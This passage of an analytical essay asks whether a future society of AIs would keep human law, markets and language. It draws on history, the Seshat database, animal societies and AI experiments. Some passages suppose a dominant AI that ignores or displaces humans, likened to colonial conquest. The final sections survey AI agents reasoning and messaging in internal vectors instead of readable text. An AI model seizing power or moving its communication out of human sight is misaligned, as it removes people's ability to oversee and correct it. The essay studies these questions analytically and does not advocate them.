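Roman law survived in a different way. As Parsons recounts, Rome lacked the institutions to hold its many peoples together, but the content of its law was sound. The Catholic Church worked much of it into canon law, and canon law and the emperor Justinian's documents together preserved the legal tradition. Italian scholars later revived the study of Rome's secular law, and the growing national states of Europe gradually adopted it. Switching costs can't explain why they adopted it, because they had to switch to it from something else. They wanted a general system of law,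 and one had survived in writing. AIs would have much better archives than medieval monks, so they could drop a human institution for a very long time and still bring it back if they found a use for it.

British colonists began to settle Tasmania in 1803, and within about 30 years killing, disease and forced removal had destroyed Aboriginal society on the main island. Aboriginal Tasmanians have descendants today, but their original languages died out. Guive considers this the most plausible case in which conquerors served their own interests by taking everything, and argues that there were no Tasmanian authorities for the colonists to negotiate with. The colonists also didn't rely on the Tasmanians for taxes, trade or records, so they lost nothing by ignoring Tasmanian languages and customs.

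AIs that had worked for years in human companies would be more like the Manchus, at least at first, since their customers, suppliers and records would use human languages and law. The comparison gets weaker as people disappear from the economy, because China always had plenty of Chinese people. After that, other AIs that still used human standards could hold AIs to them. An AI that became powerful enough in its first week to ignore everyone else would be more like the colonists.

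These conquests are evidence about how particular laws and languages survive, but they cannot show whether a society could do without law. Even in Tasmania, where the break was most complete, the colonists replaced one people's customs with English law, language and money. Comparing societies that grew up separately is a better way to find out whether large societies need law.

### Parsons's list

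Parsons named ten developments that he thought any society would need to advance beyond a certain point. He thought every known human society had four of them: religion, language, kinship and technology. Two more, social ranks and explicit justifications for the rulers' authority, helped societies outgrow the family as their basis. The last four were bureaucracy, money and markets, a general legal system, and the "democratic association", whose members elect their leaders.

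Some of these developments solve problems that AIs don't have. Parsons traces kinship to the way mammals reproduce and to the long training that human children need. Neither applies to AIs that copy themselves. He valued social ranks partly because they loosened the grip of kinship on who could do what, so AIs would have less need of them too. (He also thought that leaders need a secure position before they will risk big changes, which might well apply to AIs.)

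His case for markets is more general, but it depends on the parties having different goals. A government that needs resources can seize them, appeal to people's loyalty, or buy them. Seizing them relies on threats. Appeals to loyalty conflict with other loyalties, as when a man whose ethnic group asks for his help worries about what will happen to his family. Buying avoids both problems because the seller can spend the money on whatever he cares about. AIs with different projects would have the same reason to prefer buying. But a copy that shared the goal of the AI asking for its help would have no family to worry about and could hand over the resources without payment.

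In 1964 Parsons also predicted that communist governments would prove unstable, and would either move towards multiparty elections or fall back into less effective forms of organisation. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and most of its former allies in Europe now hold such elections. But China's Communist Party still rules alone, over the second-largest economy in the world. China did bring back markets, which fits Parsons's warning that societies that restrict markets too much would suffer in the long run. This history therefore supports his list more strongly on markets than on elections, which is a reason not to treat all ten items as equally necessary.

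### Ten thousand years of data

Parsons chose his own examples, but Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) tried to take a fairer sample in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*. They divided the world into ten regions and picked three places in each, one where centralised states appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. They listed every political unit they could identify in each place at 100-year intervals, from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900. This gave them 414 societies, which they entered in a database called Seshat.

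Research assistants, guided by historians and archaeologists, recorded up to 51 facts about each society, such as whether it had full-time judges, courts or written records, and what its most advanced form of money was. Turchin and colleagues combined these facts into nine measures. Three were of size (total population, territory and the population of the largest city). The other six covered levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, types of texts, and money.

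They then used principal component analysis, which finds the single scale along which the societies differ most. If the nine measures were unrelated, the best scale would account for about a ninth of the variation, or 11%. The actual scale accounted for 77%. Every measure rose with every other, though money was more loosely connected to the rest.

They also checked whether the pattern held across continents. They set aside the societies in one region, worked out from the others how the nine measures were related, and used the result to predict each measure in the missing region. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means a prediction no better than guessing the average. Across all regions, the scores ranged from 0.84 for population to 0.53 for government and for money. The typical score was 0.91 in North America but only 0.08 in Southeast Asia, which had just eight societies to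 predict. North America is a good test because its early states developed without contact with those of Europe and Asia.

The best evidence from history for the functional view is that societies that had never heard of one another each developed officials, hierarchies and public works together as they grew. Turchin and colleagues also point out that people invented writing separately in western Eurasia, East Asia and Mesoamerica.

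The 77% is less impressive than it looks, however, because a high figure was likely from the start. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) note in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* that Turchin and colleagues had picked nine measures that one would expect to increase together. The figure also covers only the features in the database, so it doesn't show that large societies need music.

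Shin and colleagues also show that a single scale can leave out a good deal. If you draw a wavy line across a wide sheet of paper, the left-to-right direction can account for 98% of the variation in where the points are and still leave out the waves. Using the second most important scale in the Seshat data, which accounts for another 6% of the variation, they found that societies tended first to grow in population and territory. That growth then slowed relative to improvements in writing, texts and money, and picked up again after those improvements. They suggest that a society reaches a size at which it can't grow much further until it gets better at storing and handling information.

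That suggestion is more useful here than the correlation because it offers a possible purpose for the writing and money. A large society of AIs would also have to keep track of a lot of information, but it might not need separate tools to do so, since every AI has a built-in memory that is better than early records such as clay tablets.

The sequence was nearly universal in the Old World regions but did not hold in the Americas. The Inca Empire, the best-known exception, governed roughly ten million people without money or ordinary writing. It required households to supply labour and kept records on knotted cords. The Inca still needed records and a way to direct work, so their case is stronger evidence against the need for any particular tool than against the need for the functions such tools serve.

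If societies fell into a few stable types, that would be further reason to think size pushes them towards one design. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, found five clusters in the Seshat data and grouped them into two broad types, one low on the main scale of complexity and one high. Shin and colleagues found similar clumping but concluded that it was probably a statistical artefact. Seshat combines histories that start at different dates and levels of complexity, and this alone can produce clumps.

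### Disputes about the data

About 18% of the entries that Turchin and colleagues needed were missing. They estimated these statistically from the entries they had, repeated the process many times, and checked whether the results changed. Tosh and colleagues objected to the estimates and proposed adding population density as another measure of complexity. In their *Reply to Tosh et al*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues answered that the method had produced few odd values and that their findings were robust to it. They added that a small, simple society can be very densely populated if it has plenty of food nearby.

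A later study using Seshat had a more serious flaw. In 2019 Whitehouse and colleagues reported that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had reached about a million people. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) showed that 490 of the 801 entries about such gods, or 61%, had been blank or doubtful, and that the analysis had counted them all as "no such gods". Most of these entries were for small societies that left no writing. When Beheim and colleagues used only the known entries, belief in such gods came before the growth. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper and have since published a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*. They say their main findings hold up.

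The 2018 study didn't count blanks as absences, so this mistake doesn't undermine it. But like much of the field, it depends on the same database. A review, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which used Seshat.

Beheim and colleagues also found that in six of the 12 regions they examined, the first record of moralising gods coincided with the arrival of conquerors or missionaries. Those regions received the belief from people who already had it, at about the same time as they became part of a larger state, rather than developing it because they had grown large. Courts or coins could spread the same way. A table of dates can therefore make it look as if large societies develop an institution because they need it, when they actually inherited it. For predicting what AIs would keep, separate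 inventions of an institution are much better evidence than the overall correlation.

Features of a society can also outlast the conditions that favoured them. Turchin and colleagues give the example of Italy, which had writing, texts and coins before Rome became a great power and kept them after the empire fell. They suggest that keeping these features makes it easier for a society to grow again later.

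### Ant colonies, bodies and firms

All 414 societies were human, so comparing them can't show which shared features come from size and which come from being human. Other living things organise on a large scale without courts or prices. A leafcutter ant colony can have several million workers, which cut leaves, grow fungus on them, carry out the waste and defend the nest. A human body has about 30 trillion cells, more than 3,000 times the number of people on Earth.

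Ant colonies and bodies have mechanisms that do part of what markets and law do. Harvester ants waiting to look for food leave the nest more readily when they meet successful foragers coming back. If food is plentiful, foragers return quickly, these meetings happen more often, and more ants go out. Each ant responds to the rate of meetings roughly as a seed merchant would respond to a price. Colonies and bodies also control some harmful behavior, though without trials or damages. In some ant species, workers destroy eggs that other workers have laid. In a body, damaged cells often kill themselves, and immune cells kill some of those that don't.

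These methods work because evolution has given the members nearly the same interests. A liver cell leaves no descendants after the body dies, and its genes reach the next generation only through eggs or sperm. A worker ant usually passes on its genes by helping the queen reproduce. Neither has much to gain from a private hoard, so neither needs property rights to protect one. Cancer is an exception, in which a line of cells multiplies at the expense of the rest.

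Large groups don't always develop law when their interests differ. Most Argentine ants in southern Europe belong to one supercolony that stretches about 6,000 kilometres along the coast. Workers from nests at opposite ends treat each other as nestmates, but where they meet a rival supercolony, they fight to the death. Decades of border conflict have led to no treaties, because ants can't make promises. Since AIs can make promises, conflict gives them a reason to develop law that ants don't have.

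Some animals trade. Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, and a larger fish that can swim to another cleaner tends to get faster service than one that can't. The fish do this without money or language. Competition for customers seems to need little more than separate parties who can each offer something and go elsewhere. AIs with different goals would easily meet that condition, but a stock exchange requires much more.

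Firms are a harder case for the functional view than ants, because their members have different interests. A manager can move someone from packing to accounts without holding an auction, and Coase's work on the cost of arranging exchange explains why this is often cheaper than hiring a contractor. Guive mentions that Amazon uses internal software and procedures to organise hundreds of thousands of people. That is more people than lived in most societies in the early centuries of Seshat's data.

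But Amazon pays wages, and its staff can leave. It learns what a lorry or a warehouse is worth from outside markets, and both it and its employees can take serious disputes to court. A firm replaces the market with instructions internally, but still relies on the market and the law outside. Amazon therefore shows that a very large group can run mostly on instructions, but not that a whole economy could.

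### Copies with one goal

Copies of an AI that all want the same outcome, such as more paperclips, would be more like cells in a body than citizens of a nation. They would have no reason to cheat one another, and if a copy developed a fault, the others could delete it and start a new one. Each human body grows from a single cell, so its cells begin with the same genes and have little time to drift apart. AIs could similarly keep their goals the same by regularly replacing old copies with fresh ones from a master version. They would lose whatever the old copies had learned, unless they could add that knowledge to the master without also adding any changes in goals.

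Hanson's picture of a society of ems has some of this. He expects the population to grow towards trillions, with most ems copied from fewer than a thousand people. He thinks the typical em would be copied for a short task and end when the task does. Ems would feel strongly attached to their "clan", all the copies of the same person. Clans might govern themselves and negotiate with each other over which legal rules apply to disputes between them.

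If a trillion ems belonged to a thousand clans, the average clan would have a billion members, and there would be 499,500 pairs of clans. Law between clans would resemble treaties between countries more than small claims court.

Ems would still be human minds with lives of their own, however, and Hanson expects them to have friends, lovers and bosses. Two copies of the same person could want the same promotion. AI copies could also compete with each other if each cared about its own bank balance, and a clan would then need internal rules as well. Such a clan would probably be most like a firm, whose members have some shared goals and some private ones, and whose managers have to watch for conflicts between the two.

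### Russia without markets, 1918–1921

Soviet Russia came close to testing what happens when people with different interests have to do without markets. Under War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took produce from peasants and banned private trade. Their 1919 platform, quoted by Guive, promised measures to prepare for abolishing money. Trotsky later recalled that Lenin had expected socialism to make Russia the greatest state in the world within six months.

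By 1921 Russia's large-scale industry was producing about a fifth of its 1913 output. Petrograd had lost more than half of its people, many of whom had gone to the countryside to find food. Illegal traders carried sacks of grain from villages to cities, and by some estimates they supplied at least half of what city-dwellers ate. In March 1921 Lenin replaced grain seizures with a tax, and the government soon made private trade legal again. A famine that year and the next killed around five million people. By about 1926 industry was back to its pre-war output.

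The policy was only partly to blame. Russia had just fought a world war and was fighting a civil war for most of this period. Enemy armies held important farming and mining regions, other countries blockaded trade, and drought helped to cause the famine. Peace came at about the same time as the return of markets, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery was due to markets.

Still, seizing grain could reduce the supply by giving peasants less reason to grow it. Suppose a peasant household needs 60 sacks of grain and could grow 100, but growing extra grain is worth the work only if the household keeps more than half of the extra. If officials take everything above 60, the household has no reason to grow more than 60, and the officials get nothing. If they take only a quarter of the extra 40, the household keeps 30, which is more than the 20 needed to justify the work. It therefore grows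 all 100, and the officials get 10.

The example would work the same way if the peasants were AIs. An AI that wanted steel for paperclips would also stop mining extra ore if a planner took all of it to make cubes. But a copy of the planner would keep mining, because it would want the cubes too. The loss of incentives would therefore hurt a society of rival AIs but not a single dominant AI.

Under War Communism, peasants also hid grain, and officials often had to guess how much there was. AIs that could inspect one another would do better. The economist Ludwig von Mises, whom Guive quotes, argued in 1922 that without private ownership of the means of production there would in the long run be only hand-to-mouth production. This was too strong, since the Soviet Union later industrialised with almost no private ownership of factories. Parsons, writing in 1964, accepted that it had achieved high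 productivity by substituting bureaucracy for markets up to a point, but he thought that moving too radically away from money had done harm even there. The later Soviet system paid wages in money and let people spend them in shops, so it was a less complete test than the first three years.

The illegal grain trade is the strongest evidence in this story for the functional view. The government banned the market, shot some traders and posted guards on the railways, but the trade continued because hungry people in the cities had things that peasants wanted. However, the traders had bought and sold all their lives. Their persistence shows how hard it is to suppress trade among people who already know how to do it, but not whether agents who had never seen a market would invent one.

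## Experiments with AI systems that learn without human examples

Researchers have trained some AI systems without any examples of human behavior. Such a system cannot copy a human feature such as language or trade from its training data, so if the feature appears, the task probably rewards it. But designers choose the task, the rewards and the available actions, and any of these choices can introduce the feature. Trade between agents is weaker evidence that AI systems would keep markets if the designers gave the agents an action for proposing swaps than if the agents had to invent swapping themselves.

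### Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the board game Go without copying human games. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the program began by playing against itself at random. A neural network took in the board position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to simulate 1,600 continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network did alone. Training then brought the network's probabilities closer to the search results and its estimates closer to the actual outcomes, which improved later searches. After about three days and 4.9 million games, the program played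 the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and won 100 games to 0.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered a lot of human Go during training. After three hours it greedily captured stones, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It also found several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals use. After 47 hours the joseki it played most often was common in professional games, but it later switched to a previously unknown variation. It learned some things in an unusual order. Beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later.

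Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Evidently, some of what distinguishes expert human play is habit that isn't needed to win.

The designers gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, a scoring method, the grid layout, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. They gave it no corner sequences, so it could not have inherited those from people. This is good evidence for the functional view, at least for useful knowledge, but the program's later preferences show that a human solution can be a step towards a better one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that human Go players have also improved by adopting AlphaGo's unconventional strategies, so a style of play that looked alien in 2016 may now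 be partly human.

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess in the same way. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts inside it. They ran positions from human games through its network, recorded the numbers inside the network, and tested whether a weighted sum of those numbers could predict a human measure such as king safety. For many concepts the predictions were poor until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly.

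McGrath and colleagues estimated how much AlphaZero valued each chess piece from how its forecasts depended on the pieces left on the board. After 128,000 training steps, the values were close to those in human textbooks, which rate a queen at about nine pawns. But the network's match with one standard measure of threats rose and then fell as the program got stronger. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found that human concepts also faded between the early and deep layers of another chess model, although that model did not learn by self-play.

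These tests find only the concepts researchers think to look for, and a concept detected in a network may not affect its moves. The piece values are better evidence than most because they come from the program's forecasts of who will win.

AlphaZero's openings developed differently from human ones. In the earliest recorded games, people nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and over the centuries they tried more first moves. AlphaZero started by playing all 20 possible first moves about equally often, then narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues report that human variety grew from the equivalent of about 1.3 equally likely moves to 3.7, while AlphaZero's shrank from 20 to about 7.

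AlphaZero also didn't prefer the same openings every time it was trained. In one famous position, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of more than 85%, and the other two gave the alternative more than 88%. Piece values came out much the same across runs because getting them wrong loses games. AIs might likewise agree with people where there is one good answer and differ, even from one another, where there are several.

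AlphaZero also learned concepts that people lacked. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if examples of it could teach a weaker version of AlphaZero and it fitted the program's own games better than human games. They tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

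The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles in total before the lessons and 24 of 51 afterwards. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provoked a small pawn move that weakened Black's king. This weakness later made it worth giving up a queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster who studied this concept called the idea "useful" but "not natural".

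The study tested only four grandmasters, and they may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange solutions. The selection of concepts matters more for predicting what advanced AIs would be like, because requiring patterns to be teachable removed 97.6% of the candidates. Many of these were probably noise or already familiar, but any idea too alien to teach would have been removed too. The study therefore shows that people can learn some machine concepts, but not how many they are unable to learn.

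Training rewarded both programs only for winning. They are therefore a good test of whether useful knowledge reappears without human examples, but they provide almost no evidence about whether humour or music would.

### Invented languages

Researchers use signalling games to test whether agents with no language will invent one. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019), a speaker network receives one of 1,000 items and sends a string of symbols to a listener network, which has to name the item from the string alone. The symbols mean nothing at first. If the speaker happens to send a certain string for item 12 and the listener guesses 12, training makes both choices more likely next time, and after enough rounds the two networks share a code.

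The most common item came up 13% of the time, a thousand times as often as the rarest. The networks gave the most common items the longest messages, whereas human languages tend to have short words for common things, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation.

The AI systems did not need long messages. In one setting, they had 40 symbols, one of which only marked the end of a message. With at most three symbols per message, including the end mark, they could form 1,561 different messages, enough to name all 1,000 items. But their average message was close to the limit of 30 symbols.

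| Code | Average length, weighted by how often each item or word occurs |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |
| English words | 3.7 |
| Networks with a penalty for length | 7.2 |
| Networks without a penalty | 29.4 |

Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener. Even before training, listener networks could tell long messages apart more easily than short ones, and the speaker lost nothing by sending them. When the researchers penalised length, common items got shorter messages, as in human languages. When the penalty was too large, the networks failed to develop a working code. People also favour longer words in experiments where these take no extra effort. Common words therefore seem to be short because speakers need to save effort. AIs would have the same need if sending symbols took time or energy away from their other tasks.

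Grammar may depend on limits too. Suppose agents need to describe ten shapes in ten colours. They could learn 100 unrelated words, or 20 words that combine, as in "red square". As *From Signals to Structure* (2026) recounts, Kirby and colleagues argued in 2015 that codes develop this kind of structure only when they must both distinguish meanings and be easy to learn. Neither pressure is enough alone, because one word for everything would be easiest to learn, and 100 unrelated words would distinguish every meaning. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes a related finding, that structure fails to develop if messages can carry too little information or if agents have enough capacity to memorise everything.

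Advanced AIs have less reason than people to have grammar, because a child has to learn a language from a limited number of examples, while an AI could give its copies a vocabulary of a billion words. But even that vocabulary would not cover things nobody had described before. An AI that needed to report a new kind of fault in a new kind of machine would still do well to build the message from familiar parts.

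Researchers can now make the codes that AI agents invent much more like human language. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) judged codes by how well training on them prepared a model for human languages. The search produced codes that did better on this test than any earlier ones. Larger vocabularies helped, partly because they allowed a few words to be very common and many to be rare, as in human languages. The researchers were looking for settings that increased the resemblance, so their results show that agents can develop such codes, but not that they usually would.

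Many earlier experiments had only two agents, or agents that could speak or listen but not both, and some let agents share their internal representations. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, removed all of these constraints and aids. They showed two randomly chosen agents from a population the same set of colours or photographs. One sent a single symbol, and the other had to pick the item it referred to. Every agent took both roles and could see only the items, the symbol and whether the guess was right, plus the correct answer after a wrong guess. The population still developed a shared vocabulary, and the more its members agreed on words, the easier the language was to learn.

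However, the researchers trained each listener to imitate the speaker's choice of word, so the agreement depended partly on that training. Because the messages were single symbols, the experiment also can't show whether a population would develop grammar. It is much better evidence that AIs would have shared conventions than that they would have anything resembling English.

### Bartering and enforcing rules

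In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022), agents learned to barter by trial and error in a simulated world, whereas the smugglers who fed Russian cities under War Communism had traded all their lives. The agents' production, consumption and prices changed in the directions that supply and demand would predict. Prices also varied from place to place, depending on which goods were plentiful locally. If apples grew mainly in the north, for example, a banana would buy more apples there than in the south.

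The agents worked out these prices without copying a human market, but the designers had supplied goods, reasons to want them and actions for bartering. Johanson and colleagues also varied the rewards, the bartering actions, the agents' design and whether agents could consume the goods they traded, and found that some choices helped trade develop while others hindered it. These results support the functional view of how agents would use a market once they could make offers. They are weaker evidence that agents would invent the practice of making offers, and learning to barter falls far short of inventing money, loans or contracts.

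Using a rule is similarly different from inventing one. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put learning agents in a world with poisonous berries. The poison acted slowly, so an agent that fell ill had trouble working out which berry was responsible. The agents did better when eating the poisonous berries was taboo, because other agents punished them for it, which warned them sooner than the illness did.

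The researchers then added a taboo against eating a harmless berry. This pointless rule made the agents learn to punish violations and obey taboos faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. This was probably because more violations gave them more practice at enforcement, which they could apply to the poisonous berries.

A rule can therefore be useful even if what it forbids is harmless. That makes it harder to dismiss odd human customs as by-products, but it doesn't favour any particular custom, since a taboo on a different harmless berry could provide the same practice in enforcing rules. AIs might not need taboos on either poisonous or harmless berries, because they could share a list of the poisonous ones or copy an agent that already knew how to enforce the rules. In the experiment, the researchers rather than the agents decided which berries were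 taboo.

Agents can learn rules without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), they inferred rules by watching what others did and avoided. They maintained the rules as members joined and left the group, and they converged on shared rules even when the group started with none. But the researchers designed the agents to follow the rules they inferred, so the experiment leaves out the temptation to cheat that makes the prisoner's dilemma hard.

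### Whether models converge on one description of the world

Some researchers think AI models are becoming more alike internally, even when their developers build and train them differently. A model turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Most models might put a cat closer to a dog than to a lorry. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as image models and language models got larger, they became more similar in which things they placed close together. They propose that models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality. Pressman uses this kind of evidence to argue that AIs would come to resemble people in other ways.

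Researchers can measure agreement between an image model and a language model by comparing nearest neighbours. From 1,000 captioned photographs, a researcher can find the ten that the image model places closest to a picture of a cat, and the ten captions that the language model places closest to the cat's caption. If four of those captions belong to the ten photographs, the overlap is 40%, compared with about 1% if the models arranged everything at random.

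Recent work has weakened the hypothesis without refuting it. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Gröger and colleagues (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement between models may come from chance or spurious correlations, which can arise more easily as models grow. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that models are surprisingly similar, but notes that better performance is linked to greater similarity only under the nearest-neighbour measure. It adds that researchers have not agreed on what the models are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that models share a structure of meanings, but rejects the idea that this structure reflects a single underlying reality.

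Agreement between language and image models is also uncertain evidence of what AIs would keep, because it might come from the structure of the world or from a human view that the models inherited. Language models learn from sentences people wrote, and image models mostly learn from photographs people chose to take. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so its piece values are better evidence, but only about chess.

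AIs that agreed completely about the world could still have different goals. AlphaGo Zero used one network to play both Black and White. If Black has a 70% chance of winning, that estimate is equally useful to both sides, but Black looks for moves that raise it and White looks for moves that lower it. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants cubes would both benefit from knowing the temperature at which steel melts. Shared descriptions of the world would make it easier for AIs to exchange scientific results or agree on what a contract means, even if their goals differed.

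An AI's goals affect which details are worth representing. An AI with no interest in music might never learn to tell a waltz from a march, unless it had to deal with someone who cared about the difference. But it could also learn the difference perfectly without wanting to hear either.

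## Experiments with AI systems trained on human culture

Language models trained on human writing can already haggle, apologise, draft contracts and write passable sonnets, so experiments with them can't show whether AIs would invent such practices themselves. Researchers can still test how much of this behaviour the models keep without human steering, by letting them reason, talk or trade while nobody edits their messages or rewards them for sounding human.

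In many of these experiments, habits may spread or fade within a conversation, but the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. A pointless human habit can easily survive this because nothing selects against it. Continued training is a harder test because it can remove any habit that the reward doesn't reinforce. Most of the experiments that continue training concern language.

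### How much a word can carry

One reason AI systems might drop words is that their internal states can hold far more information. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To pick each token from a fixed vocabulary, it first computes a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the state of its work. With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits of information. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, about 3,855 times as much. Matching that capacity would take roughly 3,000 English words.

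Longer messages carry more information, but the amount grows slowly with length. *StateBridge* (2026) puts the limit for a 64-token message at about 1,101 bits. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 methods of latent communication, points out that choosing a single token discards the alternatives and the probability the model assigned to each. Text also duplicates work, because the sender has to write the message one token at a time and the receiver has to process it again.

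However, the amount of information a system can store is a poor guide to what it stores. A photograph of a one-page contract can take up a thousand times as much storage as its text. The extra data records details that no court needs, such as the grain of the paper and the angle of the light.

When AI agents exchange vectors instead of text, much of what the vectors hold may not be part of the message. Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, set out to show that models have ideas too rich for text. Wenzel split models' internal states into separate features and found that turning a state into text and back destroyed 88% of the features. Yet agents that exchanged vectors did no better than agents that exchanged text on tasks about concepts in different languages. Wenzel concluded that the lost features mostly described surface form, though harder tasks might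 give a different result. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, an analysis of a four-agent system, likewise found that most of the available space in the vectors went unused.

### Reasoning without words

A model that reasons step by step normally writes a token, reads it back and continues from there. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) had a small model reason without writing out its steps. The model fed its last internal vector back in as the next input and returned to words only for the answer.

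The tests used school maths problems and logic puzzles about invented categories, in which Alex might be a "grimpus" and every grimpus a "rorpus". The vectors let the model consider several lines of reasoning at once. In one puzzle, it first gave "lempus" the highest score of four options, 0.33. One step later, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different option. A model that had already written down "lempus" would have had to backtrack.

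The model learned this in stages, starting with written solutions. At each stage, the researchers replaced another written step with vectors. They also tested the staged training and the vectors separately.

| How the model worked | School maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Reasoned in words | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Reasoned in vectors, taught in stages | 34.1% | 97.0% |
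| Taught in stages, no vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Reasoned in vectors, no stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

The model that reasoned in vectors scored 97% on the logic puzzles, but a model that went through the same stages without vectors did almost as well. Vectors helped substantially in maths, though reasoning in words worked better. A model that had to work out for itself how to reason in vectors did no better than one that didn't reason.

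Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that latent methods before theirs did worse than written reasoning in models with more than a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and that the gap grew with model size. In a model with 3 billion parameters, their method came within one point of written reasoning on school maths and cut reasoning time by a factor of 2.5 to 6.9.

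Fan and colleagues trained a model to reason in internal vectors instead of written steps, comparing each vector with the matching token of a written solution during training. Afterwards they could read most of the written steps back out of the vectors, along with some valid alternatives that the model had never seen in training. The model no longer writes its reasoning down, but it still reasons largely in the way it learned from written solutions. This is a deeper inheritance than the English language, and AI systems could keep it even after they stopped using words.

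### Sending vectors instead of messages

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results for latent communication. They built teams from copies of one model in different roles, such as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each agent passed on its cache, the working memory a model builds up as it reads and thinks, and the next agent continued from there. Compared with single models and teams that exchanged text, these teams were up to 14.6% more accurate. They also produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens and finished about four times as fast.

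The second agent may score higher without using what the first one sent. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested for this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by swapping the messages, and found that vectors can carry facts. In one test, the sender saw four invented names, each paired with an invented word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, one model answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache about irrelevant pairings, it scored 23% to 25%, about what guessing among four names would give.

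On standard tests, the receiver could often solve the problem alone. A cache from the wrong problem scored within 2.8 points of a cache from the right one on these tests, and 2.8 points was the average advantage over text that Zou and colleagues had reported for such teams. On medical questions, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping in one from another question lowered it by only 0.4. Apparently, the receiver needed a normal-looking cache, but the cache's content mattered little.

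Other tests had mixed results. Zhang and Emu (2026) found in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* that latent messages raised a small model's score on hard maths problems by 15 points. About 8.3 of those points remained when the message came from a different problem, so 6.7 depended on the content. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports that removing the latent transfer did not reduce performance in maths and science. The transfer helped in programming, but agents that exchanged text did much better, though more slowly.

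Most messages in a large society would tell the receiver something it couldn't work out alone, such as whether a shipment has left. The closest match to this is Cheng and colleagues' test with invented names, in which text did about as well as the cache or better. One model scored 100% with either the right cache or the pairings as text, and another scored about 85% with the cache and nearly 100% with text. The researchers included text to check that the questions were answerable, not to compare the two channels. For now, the best reason to send vectors is that they save time and computing.

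### Why different minds still need words

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of the same model can share their caches directly, but different models generally need translation. Two models may both represent steel well but use different numbers for it.

In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave one model a passage and another model the same passage with the answer blanked out. They then gave the second model part of the first one's internal state. When both were copies of the same model, some methods let the second answer almost as if it had read the full passage. Every attempt to share internal state between different families of models failed.

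When Deng and colleagues replaced entries in a model's cache with the most similar entries the same model had produced elsewhere, accuracy fell to zero. It was 66.5% with the correct entries and 18% with no help. By contrast, a reader can usually understand a sentence with a misspelt word in it.

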